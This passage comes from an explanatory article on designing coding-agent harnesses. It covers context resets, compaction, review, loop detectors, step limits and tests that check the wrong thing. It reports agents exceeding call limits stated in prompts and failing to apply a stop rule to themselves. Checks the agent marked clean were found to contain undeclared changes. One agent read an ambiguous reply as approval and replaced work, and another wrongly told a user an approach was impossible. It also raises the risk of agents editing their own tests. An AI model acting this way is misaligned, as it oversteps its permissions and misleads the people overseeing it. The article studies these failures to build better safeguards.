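A harness can guard against such gaps by storing the old session where the agent can search it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a permanent log of each session outside the context, because it is hard to predict which details later steps will need. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that archives whatever the model compacts. GPT-6.1 Sol went back for archived material after 19% of its compactions, and Kimi K3 after 7%.

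### The Ralph loop

The best-known method built on resets is named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (Huntley, 2025) describes its purest form as a one-line script. The script starts a coding agent with a prompt from a file, waits for it to finish, then starts a new session with the same prompt, over and over. Huntley used the method to build a programming language called CURSED.

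In each round, the agent reads the specifications and a plan file, chooses the most important unfinished item and works only on that. It searches the code to check that the item doesn't already exist, makes the change and tests that part of the program. Once the tests pass, it updates the plan and commits the code. The next agent receives the same prompt, unless Huntley has edited it, but picks a different item because the plan and the code have changed.

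Huntley worked with a context window of about 170,000 tokens and found that results got worse as it filled. He therefore accepts the waste of reloading the specifications every round, and has subagents do the heavy reading. His prompt allows hundreds of subagents to search and study the code, but only one to build and test it, because many builds at once would slow each other down.

Agents also leave notes for later rounds. Huntley asks them to explain in each test why it matters, since a later agent won't have the original reasoning and may need to decide whether to change or delete the test. When an agent works out the right command for running the program, it adds the command to an instruction file.

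Huntley acknowledges that agents sometimes miss existing code in a search and write it again, or leave placeholders instead of finished features. Some mornings he found a project that no longer compiled, and had to choose between restoring an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix it. He has deleted the plan several times and had agents write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications.

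A clean context also can't correct a mistake in the files. The CURSED specification gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, and every new agent loaded that contradiction during the month it took Huntley to notice.

Running the loop for too long causes other problems. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes "overbaking", in which agents start adding strange features, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) reports good results from repeated runs for moving code between languages and for performance experiments, but little success with code he cares about. Models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local safeguard, and he finds that these safeguards accumulate over repeated runs until the program is hard to understand. He criticizes both loops that continue the same session and loops that start a new one, so a clean context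 may not be the cause.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the Ralph loop on 102 long programming tasks in *LoopsBench*, and it completed only 7.84% of them. Claude Code's goal mode completed 17.65% and Codex's 20.59%, each also on 102 tasks. These modes keep the agent working towards a stated goal and compact the context when necessary. A Claude Code workflow that hands work to subagents completed 24.11% of 112 tasks.

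The researchers warn that this was not a controlled comparison, because the models and settings differed. Judging by the run names, the Ralph loop used Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code's goal mode used the older Opus 4.6, so a weaker model is not an obvious explanation for the loop's low score. But the result covers only one version of the loop, whereas Huntley continually adjusts his prompts as he watches the agents work.

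Another experiment in *LoopsBench* was more favourable to restarts. The share of completed tasks rose from 16.96% to 25.00% when the harness restarted Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with a new context and the existing files, for up to three rounds by default. However, the restarted agents had more chances to work, and the experiment did not give an agent the same extra chances in a continuing session.

### Wrapping up early as the context fills

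Resets can also help with some models' tendency to finish their work prematurely. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

Compaction did not solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the behaviour can persist because compacting a session does not give the model a clean context. Context resets worked and became an essential part of the harness, but they used more tokens, added delays and made the set-up more complicated.

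Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way. Anthropic then removed the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. It later wrote that the resets had become "dead weight". This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and it gives no figures for how often either one stopped early.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the largest puzzles, with 12 disks, needed at least 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits.

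A panel of language models looked for responses in which the model gave up on the grounds that the task was too long. These made up 73.4% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% by DeepSeek R1 and 10.7% by Sonnet 4.5. Models overestimated the tokens required by about 24% in responses that expressed this concern and underestimated them by 19% in the others. The researchers asked for these estimates after the model had responded, so the estimates don't prove that a bad estimate made the model give up.

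Sonnet 4.5's low figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, because the puzzle took a single response and Anthropic saw the problem in long sessions that were filling the context window.

Current models still differ in how they handle a full context. Devoto and colleagues gave four models a tool for compacting their own history and warned them when they neared a 64,000-token limit. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually returned an answer. Because the limit was real, answering at that point was not necessarily a mistake. But on the document research questions, Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness did, except at the larger limits.

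Models can also compact their context too soon. When Devoto and colleagues removed an instruction to wait until the context was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token limit and Opus 5.5 at 16%. Without the instruction, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about eight points lower at limits of that size or larger than they did when the harness managed compaction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

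Part of the difficulty is that models estimate the length of their context poorly. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that their estimates improved when the harness showed them a token count, especially near the point where they had to estimate. *CTXAgent* (2026) found that Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder failed to manage their context successfully even with tools to do so. Training may help. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent trained to choose when to compact. The agent's success rate fell when the researchers ignored its choices.

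A team that adopted resets for one model should therefore try a few long jobs without them when it switches to another.

### Shortening the context without changing the task

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a cleaner context by giving agents the same SWE-bench Verified tasks and changing only the history they saw. The agents either kept the full history, hid tool output older than the last ten steps, or had a model summarise older steps. Hiding output removed old file contents and logs from the context but kept the agent's reasoning and commands, including its failed attempts. The table shows three of the five model set-ups.

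| Model | Keep everything | Hide old output | Summarise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. For the first two models, both methods roughly halved the cost without reducing the success rate. For Gemini with reasoning, both methods significantly reduced the success rate, and summaries reduced it more. The tests used 2025 models on fairly short repairs, but the results suggest that most of the saving comes from removing old output, which doesn't require a reset.

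Summaries also made some agents work for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with hidden output. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found a related problem in agents that analyse data. In a group that tended to stop early, compaction raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%.

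Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing an actual reset in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 96 SWE-bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three attempts, and stopped a successful run on each after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. Opus 4.8 then resumed the task from the original request, with no more actions than the first run had left. The table shows how often it succeeded, with the summary results averaged over the 12 models that wrote the summaries.

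| What the resuming agent had | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original code, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| The partly edited code, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| The partly edited code and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

The second row is close to a reset without a handover note. With only the saved edits, the agent finished more than half the tasks, far more than when it started over with the same number of actions. Adding a summary made no clear difference early in the run but added about 14 points later, when there were more decisions and rejected ideas to pass on.

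The third row also resembles a reset with a handover file, because the agent received only the request, the code and a short text. The two methods differ mainly in when the agent writes the text and whether a person can read and correct it first.

Poor summaries misled agents in different ways. In failed runs where the summary had left out something critical, agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Other summaries presented a tentative idea as settled fact. This error was more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used all their allowed actions.

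The test had no group that continued with its full history, so the table can't show how much the agents lost by giving it up. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had solved every time, but even an agent with its full history might not solve all of them again within the same number of actions. The coding runs also averaged under 9,000 tokens, far too short for the problems that resets are meant to prevent to appear.

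*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compares compaction with continuing without it, but in only one case. A user asked for text copied from a terminal to arrive without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to change the terminal program's own copy function and decided to use it. The harness compacted the session before the agent wrote the code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

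The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. After the harness's usual summary, it kept to it in 13 of 35. With GPT-6.1 Terra, it did so in none of 20, and every summary described the session as a finished investigation that found no way to change the copy function.

Woolford and Suzuki's own method did better, at 24 of 35 runs with Qwen. It keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, shortens each tool call to a brief record and lets the agent search the old session. They chose this case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the rates don't show how often compaction causes such reversals. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the summarising model never received. A line in a progress file, written before compaction, would have recorded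 the decision.

### Separating a clean context from a smaller task

The Ralph loop gives each agent a new context and limits it to one item. Either change could improve the results. A small task is easier to finish whatever else is in the context, and it leaves less time for the context to fill. None of the experiments described here varies both, so they can't show how much each contributes.

Anthropic's experience comes closest to separating the effects of resets and small tasks. It dropped resets with Opus 4.5 but still had the agent build one feature at a time until Opus 4.6. This suggests that small tasks can be useful without resets, but Anthropic changed models between the two decisions and published no scores that isolate the effect of either one.

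A proper test would need four groups of agents. Two groups would work on the whole job and two on one feature at a time. In each pair, one group would continue in a single session and the other would start fresh at set points. All four would need the same model, files and total number of steps. Until someone runs such a test, it remains possible that developers who get good results from the Ralph loop could get most of them by asking for one feature at a time in an ordinary session.

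### Review in a fresh session

An agent may also check finished work better in a new context, because it doesn't see the reasoning that led to the mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as working days.

Song compared four ways of reviewing the work and scored each by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

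| Review arrangement | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Fresh session with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session with only the finished work did significantly better than a second review in the original session, but did not differ significantly from the other two arrangements. All four missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so none was a dependable check.

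An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later excluded one set of single reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, which left their origin uncertain. Without that set, the advantage over a single review in the original session was no longer significant. The remaining comparison is also flawed because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also describes a follow-up experiment where a second round of review lowered performance and raised false alarms by 62%.

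Withholding the request from the reviewer did not hurt in Song's test, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the request can catch only some coding mistakes. It could notice that a function counts Saturdays as working days, but not that a 60-minute session limit should be 30 minutes.

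## Checks and stopping rules outside the agent's judgement

A reviewer in a fresh session is still a model reading text, so it can miss a fault just as the first agent did. A program can apply some rules without a model's judgement.

Suppose the instructions for the shop project include "try a repair at most three times, then ask me". To obey, the model has to keep count, recognise its fourth idea as a fourth attempt, and give this one sentence enough weight among thousands of lines of logs. If it fails at any of these, nothing else stops it. The harness could count failed test runs and return control to the developer after the third, regardless of what the model has written. This enforced rule is cruder, though, because an agent may fail three test runs while making progress.

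### One loop, with its limits in code and in the prompt

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule on a real task, translating the particle-physics program MCFM from Fortran to C++. An author agent translated files, a reviewer agent checked them, and the pair repeated this for up to five cycles.

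In one version, the researchers' own harness, CodeScribe, capped the author's model calls in each cycle and rejected any command not on an approved list. In the other, Claude Code ran the same loop with an unrestricted command line, and the limits were stated only in the prompts.

The author agent never exceeded its limit on model calls in CodeScribe, but it often did in Claude Code, where it made 67 calls in one cycle against a limit of 30. The researchers also had Claude Code run many author agents in parallel. The table covers the runs that used Claude Opus 5 for all or part of the work.

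| Set-up | Runs | Files translated | Cost per file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeScribe loop, limits in code | 3 | 12–15 | $0.95–1.07 |
| Claude Code loop, limits in the prompt | 2 | 13–15 | $1.18–1.88 |
| Claude Code, parallel authors | 3 | 13–16 | $1.98–2.91 |

The overruns are direct evidence that the limits in the prompt did not hold. The costs are weaker evidence, because the two harnesses also handle caching differently, and the cheaper Claude Code loop had a note from an earlier run that steered it away from a troublesome folder. The similar file counts mean little, because in every run a script blocked new work while three finished groups of about five files awaited a person's approval. Even a much faster agent would have stopped at around 15 files.

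Enforcement also wasted some effort, since the agent had to call the model again after each rejected command. Claude Sonnet 5 made 130 and 148 tool calls per file in its two CodeScribe runs, compared with 40 in its single Claude Code run. Dhruv and colleagues attribute some of the extra calls to the restricted command line. All three runs translated only three files.

### What repetition detectors catch

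Several harnesses check whether an agent is repeating itself. OpenHands documents its rules in *Agent Stuck Detector*, OpenClaw in *Tool-loop detection* and OpenRouter in *Doom loop detection*. Google's Gemini CLI is open source, and its loop-detection threshold is copied in koda-core's *loop_guard.rs*, which is part of another open-source harness.

| Harness | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
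| OpenHands | The same action and result 4 times, the same action with an error 3 times, 3 messages in a row without progress, two actions alternating for 6 cycles, or repeated context-window errors | The harness can halt the run |
| Gemini CLI | The same tool and arguments 5 times in a row | A warning to the model, then a stop if it loops again |
| OpenClaw | The same tool and arguments in a row | A note on the 3rd call, a stop on the 20th |
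| OpenRouter | The same call again after the model has seen the result | The developer sets the thresholds |

Small differences in these rules determine which repetition they miss. As described, OpenHands compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as its command, so an agent could repeat a command without triggering a match if it worded its reasoning differently each time. OpenClaw ignores results and resets its count after any different call. It also exempts tools designed to be called repeatedly, such as one that waits for a job to finish.

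The test suite for koda-core includes a case in which an agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, 20 times in a row. The detector must not flag this, because programming normally works this way. But an agent repairing the wrong problem produces the same sequence, and in the Terminal-Bench runs that behaviour wasted more steps than plain repetition did. OpenRouter keeps counting repeated calls when other tools are used in between, so it could detect the repeated test command, but it would also count a streak for an agent that runs the same tests after each useful edit.

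A simple guard can greatly reduce repeated tool calls in Qwen Code, which shares code with Gemini CLI. In *fix(core): hard-stop repeated identical tool calls* (he-yufeng, 2026), a reviewer connected the harness to a simulated model that always requested the same command. Without the guard, the harness ran the command 60 times, stopping only when the simulation stopped requesting it. With an early version of the guard, the harness ran it nine times.

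That version protected only the interactive terminal. In the unattended mode, the command still ran 60 times, so the developers moved the guard into the core program and lowered the threshold to five. When the simulated model added one different call to every batch of repeats, the early version blocked the repeats, but the model kept sending requests until the simulation ended.

To catch less obvious loops, Gemini CLI periodically uses a model to check whether the agent is stuck, according to comments in Google's code. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, reported that this check was flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The model had received the agent's recent steps but not the user's request, so the fix added the request. The monitor of the Terminal-Bench runs similarly did better when it was given the task's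 requirements.

The same change moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40. The median failed run on Terminal-Bench lasted 27 steps, so a check at turn 40 would come after most such runs had ended.

aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback* has the Gemini CLI harness respond to the first loop it detects by sending the model a message asking it to step back and rethink its approach. A second detection ends the run, even if the second loop is of a different kind. The message gives the model a chance to recover, but it can't identify which earlier assumption was wrong.

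Detectors also interrupt agents that are not looping. In LyalinDotCom's bug report, *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, a single slow search set off the warning. A Cursor user reports in *False positive in Agent Looping detection* that the harness cut off an explanation of internet addresses because one address, written in binary, contained long runs of zeros. Neither report establishes how often this happens.

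### Limits on steps and spending

A limit on the number of rounds or runs can stop a looping agent even if nothing detects the loop. The main agent in koda-core stops after 200 rounds, and the user can then allow 50 or 200 more. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes how an unattended job pauses after 100 runs. Gemini CLI does not limit the number of turns in a session by default.

It matters whether a limit counts calls or money. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a user reported that an app had made 83 calls to the model in a day, which cost more than £400, and that some tool loops had lasted for hours. The app would have stayed within a limit of 100 calls but exceeded a spending limit of £50.

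Any limit can also cut off an agent that is doing well. The comparison of 19 agents found that thorough agents sometimes need more steps than careless ones. The developers of koda-core later removed their 20-round limit for subagents, preferring to rely on the model and the repetition detector. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) keeps a limit but reserves part of the budget so that a forced stop still leaves a written handover.

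They also work out how many attempts a job can use when a later failure sends the agent back to a task it had already finished. Each such repair can restore the attempts that earlier tasks have used up. If task *i* allows *mᵢ* attempts and the whole job allows *R* repairs, then

most attempts possible = (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

Ten tasks with three attempts each allow at most 30 attempts without repairs and 90 with two repairs. The repair limit has to cover the whole job, because if each task had its own renewable allowance, two tasks could keep reopening each other forever.

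### What a check and a retry add

Limits stop the agent, but only a check shows whether the work is right. In the earlier example, an agent with 99% accuracy on each of 100 independent steps had a 36.6% chance of finishing without a mistake.

Splitting the job into ten tasks of ten steps doesn't by itself change the chance of success. Each task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the probability that all ten succeed is (0.99¹⁰)¹⁰, still 36.6%.

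If a perfect check follows each task, and a failed task gets one independent retry from clean code, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.0956², or 0.9%. Each task then succeeds 99.1% of the time, and all ten succeed about 91% of the time. On average the agent repeats just under one task, so retries add about ten steps, on top of the checking.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole job is right |
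|---|---:|
| No checks, one long job or ten short tasks | 37% |
| One perfect check at the end, one retry of the whole job | 60% |
| Perfect check after each task, one retry per task | 91% |
| The same, but the check misses one failed task in five | 76% |
| Perfect check, but half of the failed tasks would fail any retry | 58% |

Small tasks help because a check can catch a mistake before the agent builds 90 more steps on it, and a retry repeats ten steps instead of a hundred.

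The last two rows are closer to real work. The retry experiment by Ye and colleagues showed that failures are far from independent. More retries can also do harm when the check is poor. If the agent cannot do a task, and the check passes each wrong attempt with an independent probability of 20%, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A loop that runs until the tests pass would then usually end with wrong code.

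The check also needs to use the right evidence. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes two kinds of check. In one, a command that measures test coverage must report success. In the other, a fast model decides whether the job is finished from what the agent has shown in the transcript. The second suits goals that no command can measure, but it works only if the agent has shown the relevant results. Some harnesses, including one of Anthropic's, instead give a separate evaluator agent access to the running program.

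### A stop rule that the agent applied itself

A rule can look like an enforced check and still depend on the agent. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, November 2026) examines the records of nine features in seven projects, nearly all built with Claude Opus 5. Five of the features were books, research papers or similar documents, not software.

In one workflow, a person approves the specification, the plan and the task list. The main agent then gives each task to a new subagent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with a list of their names, sizes and modification times recorded at the start of the round. If a file that no task declared has changed, work should stop. But the main agent also judges the result and decides whether to stop.

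The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. The rest were not all failures, because two features had been interrupted and two were still under way. In 247 checks, the main agent flagged 11 for undeclared changes:

- Six came from a program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage.
- Three came from changes that the main agent made at the researchers' request or with their authorisation, according to at least part of the record.
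- One came from a test command that rebuilt some files.
- One came from a subagent that ran an extra check and left files behind.

The check stopped the work four times, three times because of the synchronising program and once because of the subagent. In four other cases the agent carried on despite the rule. In the remaining three, the round stopped or paused for another reason.

The agent recorded these counts itself, and the researchers found further undeclared changes in checks it had marked as clean. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the file lists or the checks kept the number of stray edits by subagents small. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code did the analysis under their direction. The study is good evidence that an agent can fail to apply a stop rule to itself, but it doesn't show how often agents in general would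 fail.

They suggest having the harness make the comparison and impose the stop. It could compare the contents of files instead of their dates and ignore known outside programs, which would have removed most of the false alarms. They did not test this.

### Tests that check the wrong thing

An enforced test can still accept bad work. Suppose a test for the shop's login limit passes if no session has stayed open for more than 30 minutes without activity. If the agent breaks the login page, nobody can start a session and the test passes. The acceptance tests in the specification avoid this because one of them requires a click at 9:20 to work.

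Bhardwaj and colleagues call a test vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. One of their own checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for law reports on a known list, so it never examined a citation to a report that didn't exist. A second kind of faulty check relies on a value the agent supplied, such as a completion mark in a file it can edit.

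Researchers found 47 faulty checks in their own catalogue of 69 loops, all of which had passed review. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When the researchers damaged work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged pieces. That rate applies only to their checks, but the jump from zero shows that a good score means little once developers have adjusted a check to the faults used to score it.

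Dhruv and colleagues first altered each translated file on purpose to check that the program's benchmark tested it. If the benchmark result changed, the unaltered translation then had to reproduce the original program's result within a set tolerance.

Even so, two incompatible versions of one file passed the benchmarks. The original file defined four levels of numerical precision. Some agents translated these as real number types, and others as plain integers. Both versions passed because the translated code never used those definitions. The specification did not define the correct translation, so the tests could not check for it. In one run, the agent flagged the file for a person to review.

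An agent that can edit the tests may also change them along with the code. Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, argues that the builder should not be allowed to change the checks or the expected results. A developer then has to correct any mistakes in them, as with Anthropic's rule against editing the feature list.

### Waiting for people

A person can catch mistakes that the tests miss, but the agent has to wait for the review. In the translation project, a CodeScribe run with Opus 5 translated 12 to 15 files in about 40 minutes, nearly as many as the gate allowed without approval. If the physicists reviewed work once a day, the agent would be idle for most of the day. The gate also kept unreviewed work to about three groups, which limited how much the agent could build on a mistake.

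Approval also depends on a clear question and a clear answer. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the main agent took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace a chapter's figures, and the researchers later had it undo the work. A harness can require a recorded approval for each added task, as Dhruv and colleagues did for each group of files, but it can't verify that the person read the work.

Faster agents put more pressure on reviewers. Gibbs cites figures from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros associated heavy AI use with 98% more merged changes and 91% longer review times in 2025. In its larger 2026 dataset, the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros thinks this is more likely because reviewers could not keep up than because teams chose to skip review.

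## Results on long projects

On a long project, an agent builds on code from earlier sessions, so a poor design choice can cause problems many changes later. Tests of single repairs can't measure this, so some researchers have asked agents to make a series of changes to the same program, or all the changes in a software release. A few companies and developers have also described the results of combining specifications, fresh contexts and checks in real projects.

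### Extending the same program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs and extend them as new requirements arrived, over 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent started in a fresh context with only the new requirements and its own code from the previous stage.

One of the programs searches source code. In the first stage, it has to find text in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it in the second stage and again in the last.

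The requirements describe only the program's external behaviour, and the agent sees neither the tests nor their results. To pass a stage fully, the program must pass every test for that stage and all earlier ones. Orlanski and colleagues also report how often it passed all the new tests and how often the core tests, which cover behaviour that the requirements state or show in an example.

They measured code quality in two ways. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity found in its most tangled functions. Each function gets a weight:

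weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every "if" and every loop. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200, and the ten small ones weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total, so erosion is 0.5. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other code.

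None of the 15 models in the paper passed every stage of any program. The table combines some of their results with newer ones from the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, published by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work.

| Model | All tests, old and new | All new tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
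| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 | $0.34 |

GPT-5.5 had the best result in the paper, fully passing 29 of the 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra raised that to only 32. Someone who tried just the main features would think GPT-6 Astra had passed more than two thirds of the stages, because most of its failures were in less obvious cases. An early fault also counts against every later stage until the agent repairs it, which lowers the scores in the first column.

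More reasoning produced tidier code but did not reliably produce more correct programs. The table shows Opus 5.5 at medium effort. At a higher setting, its erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and its cost rose to $4.17 per stage, but it fully passed only 12.8% of stages, slightly fewer than at medium effort.

### Untidy code and later failures

Erosion rose in 77% of the paper's runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly the same pair of branches repeated for each of seven options. Orlanski writes in a blog post that Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex tended to add too many layers of abstraction.

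Between the first and last stages, the average cost per stage more than doubled, and the share of programs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The paper's figures give little evidence that the state of the code caused these changes. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). It predicted the next stage's cost slightly better (0.167), but the number of lines was a better predictor of both cost (0.502) and pass rate (−0.212). Later stages may simply have been harder. Researchers could check by giving some agents a well-organised version of the program halfway through.

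Agents' code scored 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, about twice the averages of 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written open-source Python projects. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average, but Snorkel AI describes a longer list of wasteful patterns than the paper does, so the two figures may not be comparable. Human code also deteriorated over time, with erosion rising in 53% of the projects that had enough history to measure it, and verbosity in 68%.

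Orlanski and colleagues calculate that agents' code deteriorated five to seven times faster than code in human projects. But they measure the agents' rate per stage of work, which adds whole features, and the human rate per interval between two randomly sampled commits, so the two rates are in different units.

They also tried prompts that asked for better code. One listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. Another told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. However, the share of stages the model fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2% with the first prompt and to 8.2% with the planning prompt.

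Across three models, the average drops were 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points, and the prompts raised costs by about 12%. The paper lists only one run for each combination of model and prompt, so chance may explain some of these differences. The code started out better but usually still deteriorated, and it improved between the first and last stages only for GPT-5.4 with the first prompt.

Agents in these runs had two of the usual aids, written requirements and a fresh context for each stage. They had no test results and were not prompted to keep a progress log or record their design decisions. These missing aids might slow the decline, but they have not been tested on this benchmark.

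### Release-sized changes

Agents also struggle with large changes to code that people wrote. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents 48 tasks built from the release histories of seven established Python projects. The agent receives the notes for the next release and any linked discussions, and has to make all the changes they describe without breaking existing behaviour. The projects' developers had changed an average of 21 files and about 610 lines per task.

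In the SWE-agent harness, GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with a published score of 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The score could drop that much even if the agent never lost track of its work. An agent with an independent 72.8% chance of making each change correctly would get all five changes right in a five-change task about 20% of the time, and many releases contained more than five. The tasks that no agent solved averaged 14.8 linked code changes, while the easiest averaged 1.7.

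GPT-5 mini also sorted the failed runs by cause. It attributed more than 60% of GPT-5's failures to misreading or not following the release notes, but no person checked those labels.

Le and colleagues report GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but their table contains higher scores. With the SWE-agent harness, GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% of tasks and GLM-5 solved 37.5%. With OpenHands, they solved only 4.2% and 8.3%. With 48 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% interval from 15% to 39%, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The gap between harnesses is too large to be chance, but it could come from a poor fit between these models and OpenHands.

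These scores are also out of date. In the later MemTrace experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more than two thirds of the tasks in its best set-up.

### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

In a 2026 trial, Anthropic combined several kinds of structure in one harness. A planner agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The specification left out detailed technical choices because a mistake in them could spread through the whole build. A builder agent then worked in sprints of one feature each. Before each sprint, the builder and an evaluator agent agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

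After the sprint, the evaluator used the program in a browser and graded it on features, function, design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the builder received a list of faults. This extended the two-agent harness of 2025, in which the builder tested its own work.

The Anthropic employee who designed the harness gave it one request, for a program that makes retro video games. The program needed editors for levels and characters, and a mode for playing the finished games. Claude Opus 4.5 built the program twice, once as a single agent and once in the harness.

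In the single agent's version, the characters appeared but did not respond to the controls. The harness turned the request into 16 features and ten sprints, with 27 test criteria for the third sprint alone. Its game was playable, although one character overlapped a platform it had landed on and a wall blocked the way through a level. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

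The single agent's game was plainly broken, but one run of each set-up can't show that the harness caused the difference. If each set-up had a 50% chance of producing a playable game, the harness would succeed and the single agent would fail in a quarter of such comparisons. The harness's designer also judged the results, knowing which set-up had produced each game, and had no fixed test.

The two set-ups also had very different budgets. If a single agent had a 15% chance of producing a playable game, 20 attempts would produce at least one 96% of the time, although someone would have to find it among the others. The single agent might also have done better if it had been given the planner's specification instead of one sentence.

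The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment too. In early runs, it found real faults but rated them as minor and approved the work anyway. Over several rounds, the designer read its logs for decisions they disagreed with and changed the prompt. As a result, the evaluator graded by the standards of the same person who later judged the trial.

### Removing parts as models improved

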